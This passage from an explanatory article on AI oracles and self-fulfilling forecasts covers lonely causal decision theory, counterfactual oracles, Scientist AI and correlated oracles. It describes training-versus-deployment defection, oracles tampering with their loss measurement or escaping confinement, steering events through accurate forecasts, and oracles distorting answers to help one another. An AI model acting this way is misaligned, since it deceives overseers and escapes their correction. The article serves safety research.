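If a reader narrows the answer down to any part of the set C and acts on that, the resulting probability is still in C, and every probability in C can arise in this way. Several sets may meet this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest one, which the oracle reports.

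To find the set of probabilities to report, one starts with the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer. One then adds to this set the probabilities that would result from reporting each of its subsets, and repeats, including any limits that the values approach. If the answers must be intervals and the response to them is suitably monotonic, the result is the interval between the no-answer probability and the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from it. For example, the oracle reports "between 10% and 30%" if the start-up has a 30% chance of success without a forecast, and "between 85% and 90%" if it has an 85% chance.

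The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, as long as it estimates people's responses honestly. But the founder who hears "between 10% and 30%" does not learn that a forecast of 90% would also have come true. Heitzig's variant of the rule includes every self-confirming number, but its range would have to run from 10% to 90%, so she would learn very little from it.

A related proposal, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is to train a predictor on a fixed body of data, so that the results of its published predictions never affect its training. This would break the loop that led Armstrong's deluded oracle to 4 and −5. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, and those answers could still change the world. Separate software that people can audit would withhold an answer if the predictor gave too high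 a probability that publishing it would cause harm.

According to Heitzig, this research programme currently leaves the choice among self-consistent answers to audited human judgement, which he proposes to replace with his rule. The founder might prefer human judgement, because a person who wanted her to succeed could pick 90%, which would be both honest and good for her. Heitzig's rule gives no weight to what she wants. Hudson and Treutlein note that an oracle making the choice itself would need to know which outcomes are good for people. Avoiding that problem was a reason for building an oracle that only answers questions.

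## Lonely causal decision theory

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) modifies CDT so that the agent treats every other decision, including its own later ones, as unaffected by what it does now. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger describe it in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). An oracle using LCDT would reason as though its answers affected nobody, so it would have no reason to prefer one possible future to another.

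Shimi and Hubinger wanted to prevent deception. An AI system might behave well during testing so that people will deploy it, and then misbehave. Nobody has defined deception precisely enough to forbid it, and people may be unable to detect it in a system more capable than they are. Shimi and Hubinger therefore looked for a broader property that would rule out deception along with some harmless behaviour. An agent that sees no way to influence people has no reason to deceive them.

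### Cutting the links

The agent begins with a causal graph of its task and then follows four steps.

1. Mark every node that represents a decision, whether it belongs to a person, another AI system or the agent itself at a later time.
2. Follow every path from the present decision to another decision, and cut the last link, the one that enters the other decision.
3. Give each cut node fixed probabilities. The agent gets these from a prior over its own acts, by averaging how the other party would respond to each of them.
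4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility in the altered graph, as CDT would.

Suppose the agent displays a message on a screen and a person reads it. LCDT keeps the link from the agent to the screen but cuts the link from the screen to the person's response, so the agent expects its choice to change what the screen shows but not what the person does.

Let h be the person's response and π(a′) the agent's prior probability of doing a′. The two theories value an act a as follows:

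CDT: Σ P(h | do(a)) · u(a, h)

LCDT: Σ Q(h) · u(a, h), where Q(h) = Σ π(a′) · P(h | do(a′)).

Q is the same for every act, even though the person really does respond to the message.

Shimi and Hubinger also considered several variants. One lets the agent's influence pass through a set number of decisions before cutting it off, but even a limit of one brings back deceptive behaviour. Another cuts the links between all decisions, including other people's, so it cannot represent people responding to one another. A third assumes everyone else will do whatever is worst for the agent, which would make the agent too pessimistic to be of much use.

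### Imitation, approval and deliberate mistakes

Shimi and Hubinger test the theory on problems that resemble the tasks and incentives of AI systems. In the simplest problem, a human takes action a with probability ¼ and action b with probability ¾, and the agent scores 1 if it takes the same action. The agent's act has no effect on the human's, so there is no causal link to cut. The expected score is ¼ for a and ¾ for b, so the agent chooses b, as a CDT agent would.

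In the approval problem, a human sees which of two actions the agent took and gives it a score of 1 for the action they wanted and 0 for the other. LCDT cuts the link from the agent's action to the human's verdict. If the agent's prior probability of taking the wanted action is 0.8, it expects a score of 0.8 whichever action it takes, so the two actions tie even if it knows exactly what the human wants. For the same reason, it expects that asking someone to open a door will have no effect on whether they open it.

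Unlike the agent in No Difference, the LCDT agent could gain by choosing carefully, getting 1 instead of 0. It misses this because its model leaves out the human's response. If a simple formula instead of a human compares the act with the wanted one, the link stays in the model and the agent chooses correctly. Koen Holtman, a researcher who commented on the post, concluded that an LCDT agent would be indifferent to everything it did if its reward came from a person, but could plan well if the reward came from a sensor.

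Repeated imitation shows what this loss is supposed to buy. Suppose there are ten rounds. In each of the first nine, the agent knows what the human will do and scores 1 for matching it. A match in the tenth round is worth 20. If the agent failed to match in all of the first nine rounds, the human will copy its tenth action, and otherwise the human will act at random. The totals are

matching in the first nine rounds: 9 + ½ × 20 = 19

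failing in the first nine rounds: 0 + 20 = 20.

CDT and EDT agents both make nine deliberate mistakes to gain influence over the human's last choice. In an LCDT agent's altered graph, the early rounds have no effect on that choice, so a mistake loses a point and gains nothing. The LCDT agent therefore matches the human every time it can. With n rounds and a final prize of 2n, its expected total is 2n − 1, compared with 2n for the CDT and EDT agents.

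A further problem concerns an agent that cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its acts, or in deployment, where nobody does. In the smallest version it faces one decision in each. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent on to deployment, with no memory of what happened. Defecting there earns 4 and cooperating earns nothing. If the agent defects with probability p, its expected total is

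p + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 4p²,

which is highest when p is ⅝. (Shimi and Hubinger give ⅓, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An agent following the best advance policy would therefore get through training without defecting 37.5% of the time.

An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer, so it is indifferent about what it does in training but prefers to defect in deployment. Since it might be in deployment, it always defects, and the overseer catches it in training. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success because developers can correct behaviour they have seen.

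### An oracle that leaves out its readers

A forecast usually changes the world because somebody reads it and acts on it. Hudson and Treutlein therefore equate a consequence-blind oracle with one that follows LCDT, since cutting the links to readers' decisions removes the forecast's causal influence. Like every CDT agent, the oracle also ignores any mere correlation between its answer and the world.

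The equivalence holds only if every path from the forecast to the outcome passes through a marked decision. Suppose a trading program automatically buys shares whenever the oracle predicts a rise, and the graph does not mark the program's purchase as a decision. The graph then still contains a causal path from the forecast to the share price, so the oracle could gain by predicting a rise in order to cause one.

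Consequence-blindness also does not determine which forecast the oracle will give. Shimi and Hubinger say they do not know how an agent should form a prior over its own decisions, but note that the prior makes no difference in their test problems. The prior does matter when the agent's act directly affects a result that another agent, further down the graph, also affects. A forecaster's score is such a result, because it depends on both the forecast and what people do after reading it.

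In the first bank example, a run was 97% likely if the forecaster announced one and 10% likely if it announced none. Let π be the forecaster's prior probability of announcing a run. Under LCDT, the chance of a run is the same for both announcements:

0.97π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.87π.

The forecaster announces a run if it calculates that the chance of one is above one half, which happens when π, its prior probability that it will announce a run, is more than about 46%. With a prior of 20%, it calculates a 27% chance and announces that there won't be a run. With a prior of 70%, it calculates a 71% chance, announces a run, and helps to cause it. An LCDT forecaster lacks an ordinary CDT forecaster's motive for causing a run, but it may still announce one because it expected to.

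If the prior accurately forecasts the agent's own behaviour, both announcements are self-sustaining. A designer could avoid this by having the oracle assume that people hear no forecast, making it similar to a counterfactual oracle.

The prior can also determine whether an LCDT agent makes long-term plans. The agent ignores its influence on its later decisions, but it may still expect those decisions to be helpful. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because, under its prior, it will probably continue the work later. A prior under which the agent never acts again would prevent such plans. One commenter worried that it would also prevent useful thinking, since an agent that reasons in several steps has to expect to take the later ones.

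### A false model or a different aim

An LCDT agent acts on a model that is false whenever people respond to its actions. Like the student who decided that studying was pointless, it ignores an influence it has. One commenter on the post doubted that a capable agent could keep doing this, because the reasoning it uses to build a causal model would also reveal the missing links.

Hubinger replied that the agent should know that the links exist but not care about them. The cuts apply only at the moment of decision, so the agent can keep learning how people respond to it. It also wouldn't choose to replace LCDT with another theory, because it would see no benefit in changing its own later decisions.

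On this reading, the altered graph describes the agent's aim. The agent wants good results, but only as far as it can get them without going through anyone else's choices. Similarly, someone might want a promotion but not want to get it through flattery, even though they know that flattering the boss works. This reading answers the charge of irrationality, since an agent can pursue an unusual aim without believing anything false.

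But a person with this attitude would avoid flattery, whereas an LCDT agent is indifferent to it. Joe Collman, another commenter, pointed out that the agent would accept any amount of harm caused through other agents in exchange for the slightest gain that didn't come through them. It might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its later self will produce the same output regardless.

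Hubinger accepted the example but said that LCDT is meant to make an agent honest about its faults, not to remove them. An agent that would delete itself in deployment would also do so in training, where developers could correct it. Collman agreed that this would prevent deception but could not see how anyone would find an LCDT agent that reliably did the right thing in training.

Hubinger suggested giving the agent the goal of imitating something trustworthy. He proposed HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent scores well by doing what HCH would do, so it does not need to influence anyone. Unlike an LCDT agent, a CDT agent with the same goal and the ability to modify itself would have a reason to tamper with its internal model of HCH, for instance by making it always give the same answer.

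This makes the inability to ask for help less damaging, but the agent then relies mostly on its model of HCH. LCDT would keep the agent from adding deception of its own, but the agent would still copy any deception by HCH. Shimi and Hubinger hope that people could at least inspect the simulation more easily, because the agent would have no motive to hide how it works. Collman replied that the agent only has to run the simulation, not understand it, so the model could be as opaque as any other.

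### Deciding what counts as an agent

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that all of LCDT's guarantees depend on marking the right nodes as decisions. If the agent models a person as a collection of cells or mechanisms, none of which is an agent, it has no causal links to cut and can manipulate the person freely. One commenter imagined such an LCDT agent reasoning that it could never influence an agent but had found useful "inputs to deterministic biological neural nets".

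They suggest two ways to get the marking right. A capable system may learn the concept of an agent on its own because it is so useful for describing the world, as a language model probably must to reproduce texts about people. Developers could also train the system to copy how humans talk about agents, since humans tend to see agency in too many things rather than too few. Excessive marking is safer, but it limits what the agent can do. If the graph treats a company's ordering system as an agent, for example, an LCDT agent will see no point in placing an order.

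Even if decisions were marked correctly, an LCDT agent could still exploit people's decisions without changing them. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of pressing button A, but the agent prefers the result of button B. By swapping the buttons' wires, the agent can raise the chance of the result it prefers from 10% to 90%. LCDT does not cut the link from the agent to the wiring, because there is no decision between them.

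A commenter raised this case, which Shimi had not considered. His first reaction was that it is misbehaviour but not deception, because the agent would see no benefit in hiding the new wiring. The commenter agreed that the agent would not try to hide it, but worried that over repeated rounds of correction, developers would train away only the tricks they noticed, leaving the others in place.

The marking problem also arises inside the simulation of HCH. Collman argued that any simulation accurate enough to be useful would contain parts that count as agents. When the agent considered adjusting its simulation, it would ignore all effects passing through those parts and so misjudge what the adjustment would do. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought the agent might find a way to simulate people without creating internal agents, which could be safer, but acknowledged that this might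 be impossible to do efficiently.

### Burning someone's kite

Collman's main objection concerns acts that change what other people can do. In his example, a person is flying a kite, and the agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, but can only gesticulate if the agent burns it.

Suppose the agent's prior gives burning the kite a probability of 10%, and the person is equally likely to do any of the three things if the kite is intact. The agent's fixed probabilities for the person are then

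moving the kite left: 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3

moving the kite right: 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3

gesticulating: 0.9 × ⅓ + 0.1 = 0.4.

LCDT requires the agent to use these figures for both of its acts. When it considers burning the kite, it must therefore expect the kite to be gone and also assign a 60% chance to the person flying it. It could avoid the contradiction by assuming that its attempt to burn the kite would fail. But almost any act with consequences changes somebody's later options at least slightly, so Collman concluded that an LCDT agent must either believe that it affects almost nothing or use an incoherent model.

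Holtman thought "incoherent" was too strong, because a causal graph always produces some prediction. Here the prediction would be that the person mimes flying a kite, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. He agreed that an agent relying on such predictions might choose badly. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence, since it arises only when the agent makes a decision and does not affect what it learns. Shimi answered that the intended use, simulating a system like HCH, does not require the agent to change anyone's options.

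Collman replied that a running program changes the world whether or not its task requires it to. He also noted that the agent's choice can depend on how the graph is drawn. If an arrow runs directly from "delete myself" to "free memory", deletion looks useful, but if the arrow goes through "memory used by my future self", and that node counts as part of an agent, deletion seems to achieve nothing. Both graphs describe the same facts, and ordinary CDT would give the same answer for each. This seems more serious than the miming, because a designer could not predict an LCDT agent's choice just by checking that its model was accurate.

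### Paying simulated copies

Another commenter, who credited the idea to James Lucassen, described how an outsider could control an LCDT agent. The outsider simulates 1,000 copies of the agent and rewards each one that performs some act the outsider wants. Suppose the act costs the real agent 1, each simulated copy receives r for performing it, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. The act's expected gain is

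(1,000r − 1) / 1,001,

which is positive if r is more than 0.001. The agent performs the act, and the outsider gets what it wants from the real one.

The same reasoning leads a CDT agent to take one box when it might be the predictor's simulation. LCDT would block this reasoning if the outsider watched each copy and then decided whether to pay, because the agent would cut the causal link from its act to that decision. But the outsider can write a simple program in advance that checks the act and pays automatically. No sensible way of marking agents would count such a program as an agent.

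The commenter suggested giving the agent a different decision theory or different beliefs about whether it is in a simulation, and thought some training methods might already produce suitable beliefs. The attack works only on an agent that values rewards inside a simulation.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have built or tested an LCDT agent. The results for imitation, approval and the other problems come from working by hand through small graphs in which the agents were already marked.

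Later discussions mention LCDT mainly as a possible remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein considered an oracle blind to all its effects ideal for safety, but they knew of no training method that would make one more likely. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), they, Hubinger and others found consequence-blindness hard to define and thought it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictive model learns. In *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026), Arun proposed getting long-range forecasts from an AI system by rewarding it for predicting its own later forecasts. He listed LCDT among the possible ways to stop such a system from making its forecasts come true, but noted that LCDT models have problems of their own and would need at least some modification to work there.

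## Oracles scored only when their answer is hidden

An LCDT oracle would ignore an influence it really has. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), cannot influence anything that affects its reward, so it needs neither false beliefs nor a causal graph with links removed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a worst case in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. If people always switched it off and never read its answers, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but it would also be useless. Their solution is to hide a few answers at random and reward the oracle only for those.

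### A reward the answer cannot steer

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Call the event that it does so H.
3. If the draw does not hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. People then read the answer.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and scores the answer against that value.

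The reward is

R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 if H happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward for giving answer o is therefore

E[R | o] = P(H) · E[S(F, o) | H].

The oracle's answer o does not affect P(H), the probability that the answer is hidden, because the draw is random. It also does not affect F when the answer is hidden, because nobody reads it, so E[F | H, o] = E[F | H] for every o. Under a proper scoring rule such as negative squared error, the oracle therefore maximizes its expected score by answering E[F | H], its honest expectation of F given that nobody sees the answer.

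In the first bank example, a run was 20% likely if nobody made a forecast and 97% likely if the forecaster announced a run. Suppose the draw hides 1% of answers. Under negative squared error, the expected reward is 0.01 × (−0.16) = −0.0016 for an answer of 20% and about −0.0075 for an answer of 97%. Announcing 97% might well cause a run, but only when the answer is shown, and the reward is then 0 whatever happens.

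Ordinary CDT with an accurate causal model recommends answering 20%. The model can include an arrow from the published answer to the run without changing this recommendation, because no path leads from the run to the reward. The oracle still has great influence over the world, since people read 99% of its answers, but it gains nothing by using that influence.

This works only if the oracle cannot influence the draw that decides whether its answer is hidden. Under negative squared error, a hidden answer can only lose points, so an oracle that could influence the draw would try to get its answers published.

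The oracle's lack of influence also allows scoring rules that favour likelier outcomes. Such rules would be risky for a public forecaster, who could make an outcome likelier by naming it. The oracle cannot do this with its scored answers, because nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke use such a rule to make the oracle name the likeliest of several outcomes and give its probability.

### What the answer describes

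A counterfactual oracle's answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose a bridge has a 30% chance of collapsing this winter if the city gets no warning, and a 1% chance if engineers repair it. They will repair it only if they read a forecast above 10%. No published figure can be accurate, because any forecast above 10% leads to a 1% risk and any other forecast leaves the risk at 30%. The counterfactual oracle answers 30%, which is what the engineers need to know to decide whether to repair the bridge.

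The same answer would mislead a haulage company that read it as the risk of driving over the bridge. The company might send its lorries the long way round all winter to avoid a bridge that the city had already repaired. If the oracle gave the same warning for a hundred bridges, about one would collapse, and people might wrongly conclude that the oracle overestimates the risk.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of gap in a small experiment. A simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, learning only when its forecasts were hidden. A company's profit was a fixed baseline between 0 and 25 if the forecast stayed hidden, and 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast if people saw it. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 earns 7.8 once people read a forecast of 6. The published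 forecasts still ranked the companies correctly, because publishing accurate baselines raises every profit by the same 30%. They were therefore reliable for choosing the most profitable company, but not for setting a budget.

The automated system must also be able to check the outcome when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment on those occasions.

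*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the design can also work without a reward. A system that predicts the next item in a sequence gets a special message whenever its prediction will stay hidden, and people use the prediction it makes when it assumes the message has arrived. The difference between this prediction and the one it makes without the message is an estimate of how much publication would change the outcome. But this comparison requires obtaining the second prediction, which is the self-confirming kind that the design is meant to avoid.

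### Risk scores in medicine

Medical researchers have proposed a similar method for updating risk scores. Doctors use a score called ASPRE to decide which pregnant patients should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. If researchers later updated the score using those patients' records, they would underestimate the risk, because the aspirin would have prevented some cases. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving a random group of patients ordinary care without a score and updating the score from that group alone.

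They also explain why a self-confirming score could be harmful. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. A score of 30% might lead to a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score would be accurate, but the patient would be worse off than if the doctor had seen the untreated risk of 50%.

Patients in the random group may miss a treatment they need because their score is hidden. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that updating the score without such a group is usually worse, because it makes the score less accurate for everyone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) cautions that a benefit to the whole population may not justify withholding scores, particularly without informed consent. But it accepts that withholding them may be the only workable method if nobody has recorded which treatments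 the scores prompted.

An AI oracle would raise the same problem. When the draw hides a warning about a bridge, the city does not repair the bridge. A hospital can spread the harm from hidden answers over thousands of similar patients and learn something from each, but a government asking about a possible war would have few similar cases to learn from and could lose a great deal without the answer.

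### Wei Dai's reading

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restates the design in machine learning terms. Each question is an episode, and hiding the answer means selecting that episode for training. The true outcome serves as the training label, and the oracle's answer must not influence it. A simple program then measures the distance between the answer and the label. The oracle keeps learning while it is in use, so it can adjust as the world changes.

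The draw comes after the oracle has answered. Dai quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if the oracle cannot predict the draw, training episodes cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so an oracle that behaves well in training should also behave well in use. Rare faults are harder to catch. If the draw selects 1% of episodes, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers will appear in training about once in a million answers.

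Dai lists several dangers that remain:

- The oracle may behave badly while it is still adjusting to a change in the world.
- It may come to believe that it is in a simulation whose owners will tamper with its training signal, and answer as they would want.
- It may predict that a hostile AI system or government will take control of its training signal, with the same result.
- If it cannot predict a person exactly, its approximation may behave like a human with different values.
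- Training may produce a system that wants something other than a low loss on the current episode.

Dai at first thought that supervised training ruled out cheating on the score, but changed his mind after an objection from the researcher Alex Turner. The program that measures the loss runs on a physical machine, and a capable oracle might tamper with it. Dai saw that training could not distinguish an oracle optimising for an answer close to the label from one optimising for a low recorded loss, since they behave the same until one has a chance to cheat. Even the first might escape confinement and change the outcome to match its hidden answer. Dai concluded that developers would need an oracle that minimises its loss while "pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label", which he called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

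As long as the confinement holds, the design doesn't require the oracle to pretend that it lacks influence. If the oracle can get around the confinement, safety again depends on the oracle ignoring an influence that it has, as under LCDT.

### Describing another world and ignoring one's influence

Hudson and Treutlein distinguish consequence-blind oracles from counterfactual ones, which describe a world that their answers do not influence. An oracle can have either property without the other.

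| World the oracle describes | Takes its effects into account | Ignores its effects |
|---|---|---|
| The real world | May choose whichever self-confirming answer suits its aims | Has no aim to steer, but may still reach an arbitrary fixed point |
| A world its answer does not influence | May distort its answer to gain something in the real world | Has no reason to manipulate either world |

Hudson and Treutlein's example of a counterfactual oracle that is not consequence-blind is a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their friends in the real one. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that describing another world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it also makes the oracle consequence-blind.

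The place of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle in the table depends on its goal. If its goal is only to maximize its reward for the current question, it has no use for its effects, even if it knows all about them. But if its goal also includes reward for later questions, it might distort an answer so that people ask easier questions next time.

Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that does not know anyone will read its answers, because it could not plan to use influence it did not know it had. They think this is much harder than training an oracle to answer questions about another world. Developers would have to remove every clue to the oracle's existence, and it might work out the truth from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

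Armstrong's extension of his idea to AI systems that act belongs with the methods that ignore influence. The designer chooses a default act â and the routes of influence that the system should disregard, such as people's responses b. The system then values an act a at

Σ P(b | â) · E[score | b, a].

This is the LCDT formula with a prior that assigns probability 1 to the default act. Armstrong has to assume that any response possible after the default act is also possible after every other act, which excludes cases like the burning kite. Unlike a hidden answer, the system's acts change people's responses.

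### Two oracles and one price

Hiding one oracle's answer does not help much if people can read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein say the same thing could happen without anyone breaking the rules, if two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors.

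Suppose a chip will cost $100 if nobody reads a forecast. If people read one or more forecasts, the price will follow the rule from the profit experiment, 70 + 0.6x, where x is the average forecast they read. A single counterfactual oracle would answer $100.

Now suppose company A has an oracle that answers a, company B has one that answers b, and the companies hide their answers at different times. When A's answer is hidden, people still read B's, and the reverse is also true. The best answers are therefore

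a = 70 + 0.6b

b = 70 + 0.6a.

The only solution is a = b = 175. If both oracles begin at $100 and repeatedly adjust to each other, their forecasts rise to $130, $148 and $158.80, approaching $175. When both companies publish this forecast, the price is 70 + 0.6 × 175 = $175. A single public oracle would reach the same self-confirming forecast.

Neither oracle has the goal of raising the price, and neither influences the price used to score it. But each oracle's published forecasts influence the price used to score the other. Both oracles get perfect scores, so nothing in their training would reveal the problem.

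When there are several self-confirming forecasts, the two oracles may also settle on a harmful one. In the second bank example, the honest forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90%. If both oracles start at 70% and adjust to each other, they move towards 90%, but if they start at 50%, they move towards 10%.

Sometimes both answers will happen to be hidden at once. If each company independently hides a share h of its answers, each oracle's best forecast is

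(70 + 30h) / (0.4 + 0.6h).

This gives about $173 if the companies hide 1% of their answers, $159 if they hide 10%, and $100 only if they hide everything. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed to a better remedy, having everyone use the same random draw. Both answers would then be hidden together, and both oracles would forecast $100. But rival companies would have to agree on which questions count as the same, and the arrangement would fail if a third company stayed out.

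Repeated questions cause the same problem even when there is only one oracle. Hudson and Treutlein expect that people who fail to get an answer will ask again, perhaps in different words. If they ask again half the time an answer is hidden, and can read the second reply, the oracle's best forecast for the chip is about $121. If they do so every time, it is $175. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows several questions to share one draw, so an operator could hide all the answers on a topic together. Someone would still have to recognise which questions were related, and people would have to go without any answer on that topic.

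Describing a world without the oracle does not solve the problem either. People in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle. The second oracle would then have to consider what people would do without it. Hudson and Treutlein think that avoiding such fixed points requires a world in which nobody can build an oracle. That world would differ greatly from the real one, and random draws could not produce training examples of it.

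### Scientist AI

The most developed recent design with a similar aim is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) credit Armstrong and O'Rourke with the idea of using counterfactual questions to deal with a forecast's effects. Their predictor answers questions of the form "if you were to output q, how likely would Y be?" for many values of q, but they do not hide its answers.

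The design keeps prediction separate from the choice of what to publish:

1. Software labels the training data by source. It records that a person *said* the earth is flat, for example, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true.
2. The predictor starts from random settings and learns from a fixed set of data, without feedback from its published answers, to estimate how probable statements are.
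3. The predictor treats a published answer as an intervention, not as evidence about the past.
4. The software that checks answers for harm first looks for one that would still be accurate after publication.

For the chip, an accurate predictor of this kind would predict a price of $100 with no announcement, $130 after an announcement of $100, and $175 after an announcement of $175. The reader could learn both the price without a forecast and which forecast would come true. This is more informative than a counterfactual oracle's answer, and it addresses Heitzig's objection to counterfactual questions.

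Scientist AI is also harder to train than an oracle scored only when its answer is hidden. When the answer is hidden, the outcome eventually occurs in exactly the situation the oracle was asked about, so the answer can be checked. Scientist AI has to estimate the effects of many announcements that nobody will make, and Heitzig points out that only the announcement actually made has an outcome to check. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the predictor on small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. They also assume that the causal mechanisms at work in the past will still apply in the future.

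A predictor can be accurate and still steer events. Bengio and colleagues describe a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

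As a safeguard, they require training to treat equally likely futures alike, a property they call consequence-invariance. A predictor with this property must treat left and right as mirror images. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right at position 5, it must forecast 25% at position −5, so it cannot move the counter towards 10 from both positions. But it could still move the counter towards 0, since swapping left and right leaves that goal unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the requirement is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour.

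They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. In words, it is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. They do not measure either number, so the strength of the guarantee depends on those arguments.

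LawZero is still building and testing the components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments are funding the next stage, including more researchers and computing power. The current guarantee covers only a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several predictors interact, as the two oracles do in the chip example.

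## Correlated AI oracles and what training selects

In the chip example, each oracle's published forecast changed the price used to score the other, although neither was trying to help. Oracles that reason alike could also help each other deliberately. Whether they would depends on their decision theory, even if each cares only about the score for its current answer.

Suppose oracles A and B answer different questions at the same time, and neither sees the other's answer. Each can answer honestly or distort its answer. Distorting costs an oracle 1 point and gains the other 3, perhaps because people who read the distorted answer become easier for the other oracle to predict. A's score depends on both choices:

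| | B is honest | B distorts |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 0 | 3 |
| A distorts | −1 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to help the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does. Here, the people asking the questions want the oracles to refuse to help each other.

Let q be A's credence that B will distort. Under CDT, honesty is worth 3q to A and distortion is worth 3q − 1, because A's choice has no effect on B's. A CDT oracle therefore answers honestly, whatever q is.

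Under EDT, A's choice can be evidence about B's. Let d be the probability that B distorts if A does, and h the probability that B distorts if A is honest. Distorting is worth 3d − 1 and honesty is worth 3h, so A distorts if

d − h > ⅓.

If d is 80% and h is 30%, distorting is worth 1.4 and honesty 0.9. If d is 70% and h is 50%, distorting is worth 1.1 and honesty 1.5, so the oracle is honest despite the correlation.

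Under FDT, if both oracles run the same procedure, A supposes that both answers change together. Distorting is then worth 2 and honesty 0. If another company built B, and B merely tends to behave like A, then A may treat the link as a statistical correlation, as with predictors that do not model the agent, and answer honestly.

### Why myopia is not enough

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle causal if it considers only the effects of its own prediction. An acausal oracle also considers what its choice implies about copies of itself, its own past and future answers, and similar systems. They consider acausal oracles more dangerous because they have more to optimise. They expect acausal oracles to be better at subtle, long-term manipulation, in cooperation with their past and future copies, while a causal oracle would be more likely to make an overt self-fulfilling prophecy at a critical moment.

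Their main worry is that acausal reasoning can undo the benefits of myopia. A myopic oracle optimizes each prediction separately, ignoring how it might affect the score for any other. A non-myopic oracle that maximizes total accuracy would have an incentive to attract a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimizes total error would have an incentive to avoid being asked anything. A myopic oracle that reasons causally has neither incentive.

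Suppose a myopic oracle answers one question a day, and distorting an answer lowers that day's score by 1 point but raises the next day's by 3. Under CDT, it is honest every day, because it cares only about today's score and distorting today's answer can only lower that. Under EDT, it may reason that if it distorts today's answer, it probably distorted yesterday's too, which would have raised today's score by 3. An oracle that always reasons this way scores 2 points more than an honest one on every answer after the first.

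Letting the oracle read its old answers would remove this incentive under EDT, because its current choice would then give it no new evidence about earlier ones. The incentive might remain for an FDT oracle that judges its policy by the probabilities that held before it read anything, as FDT's defenders do in the bomb case. Reading old answers also wouldn't reveal later ones. Hudson and Treutlein think the problem is especially likely if the oracle expects more questions before the present one is resolved, because its later answers could still influence the outcome.

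### Superrational oracles

In 2019, Armstrong considered what would happen if counterfactual oracles were superrational, meaning that each expected others who reason the same way to reach the same conclusion, and chose accordingly. A counterfactual oracle cares only about occasions when its own answer stays hidden. Its published answers do not affect its score, so it can use them to help another oracle in return for help on the occasions it cares about.

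Suppose, in the example, that each company independently hides a share s of its oracle's answers. An oracle pays the cost of distortion only when its answer is hidden, and it gets the other's help only if people can read the other's answer. If both oracles distort, each one's expected gain on a scored answer is

3(1 − s) − 1 = 2 − 3s.

With 1% of answers hidden, that is 1.97. A shared random draw would remove this gain, but Armstrong pointed out that each oracle must also be confident that no other oracles are outside the arrangement.

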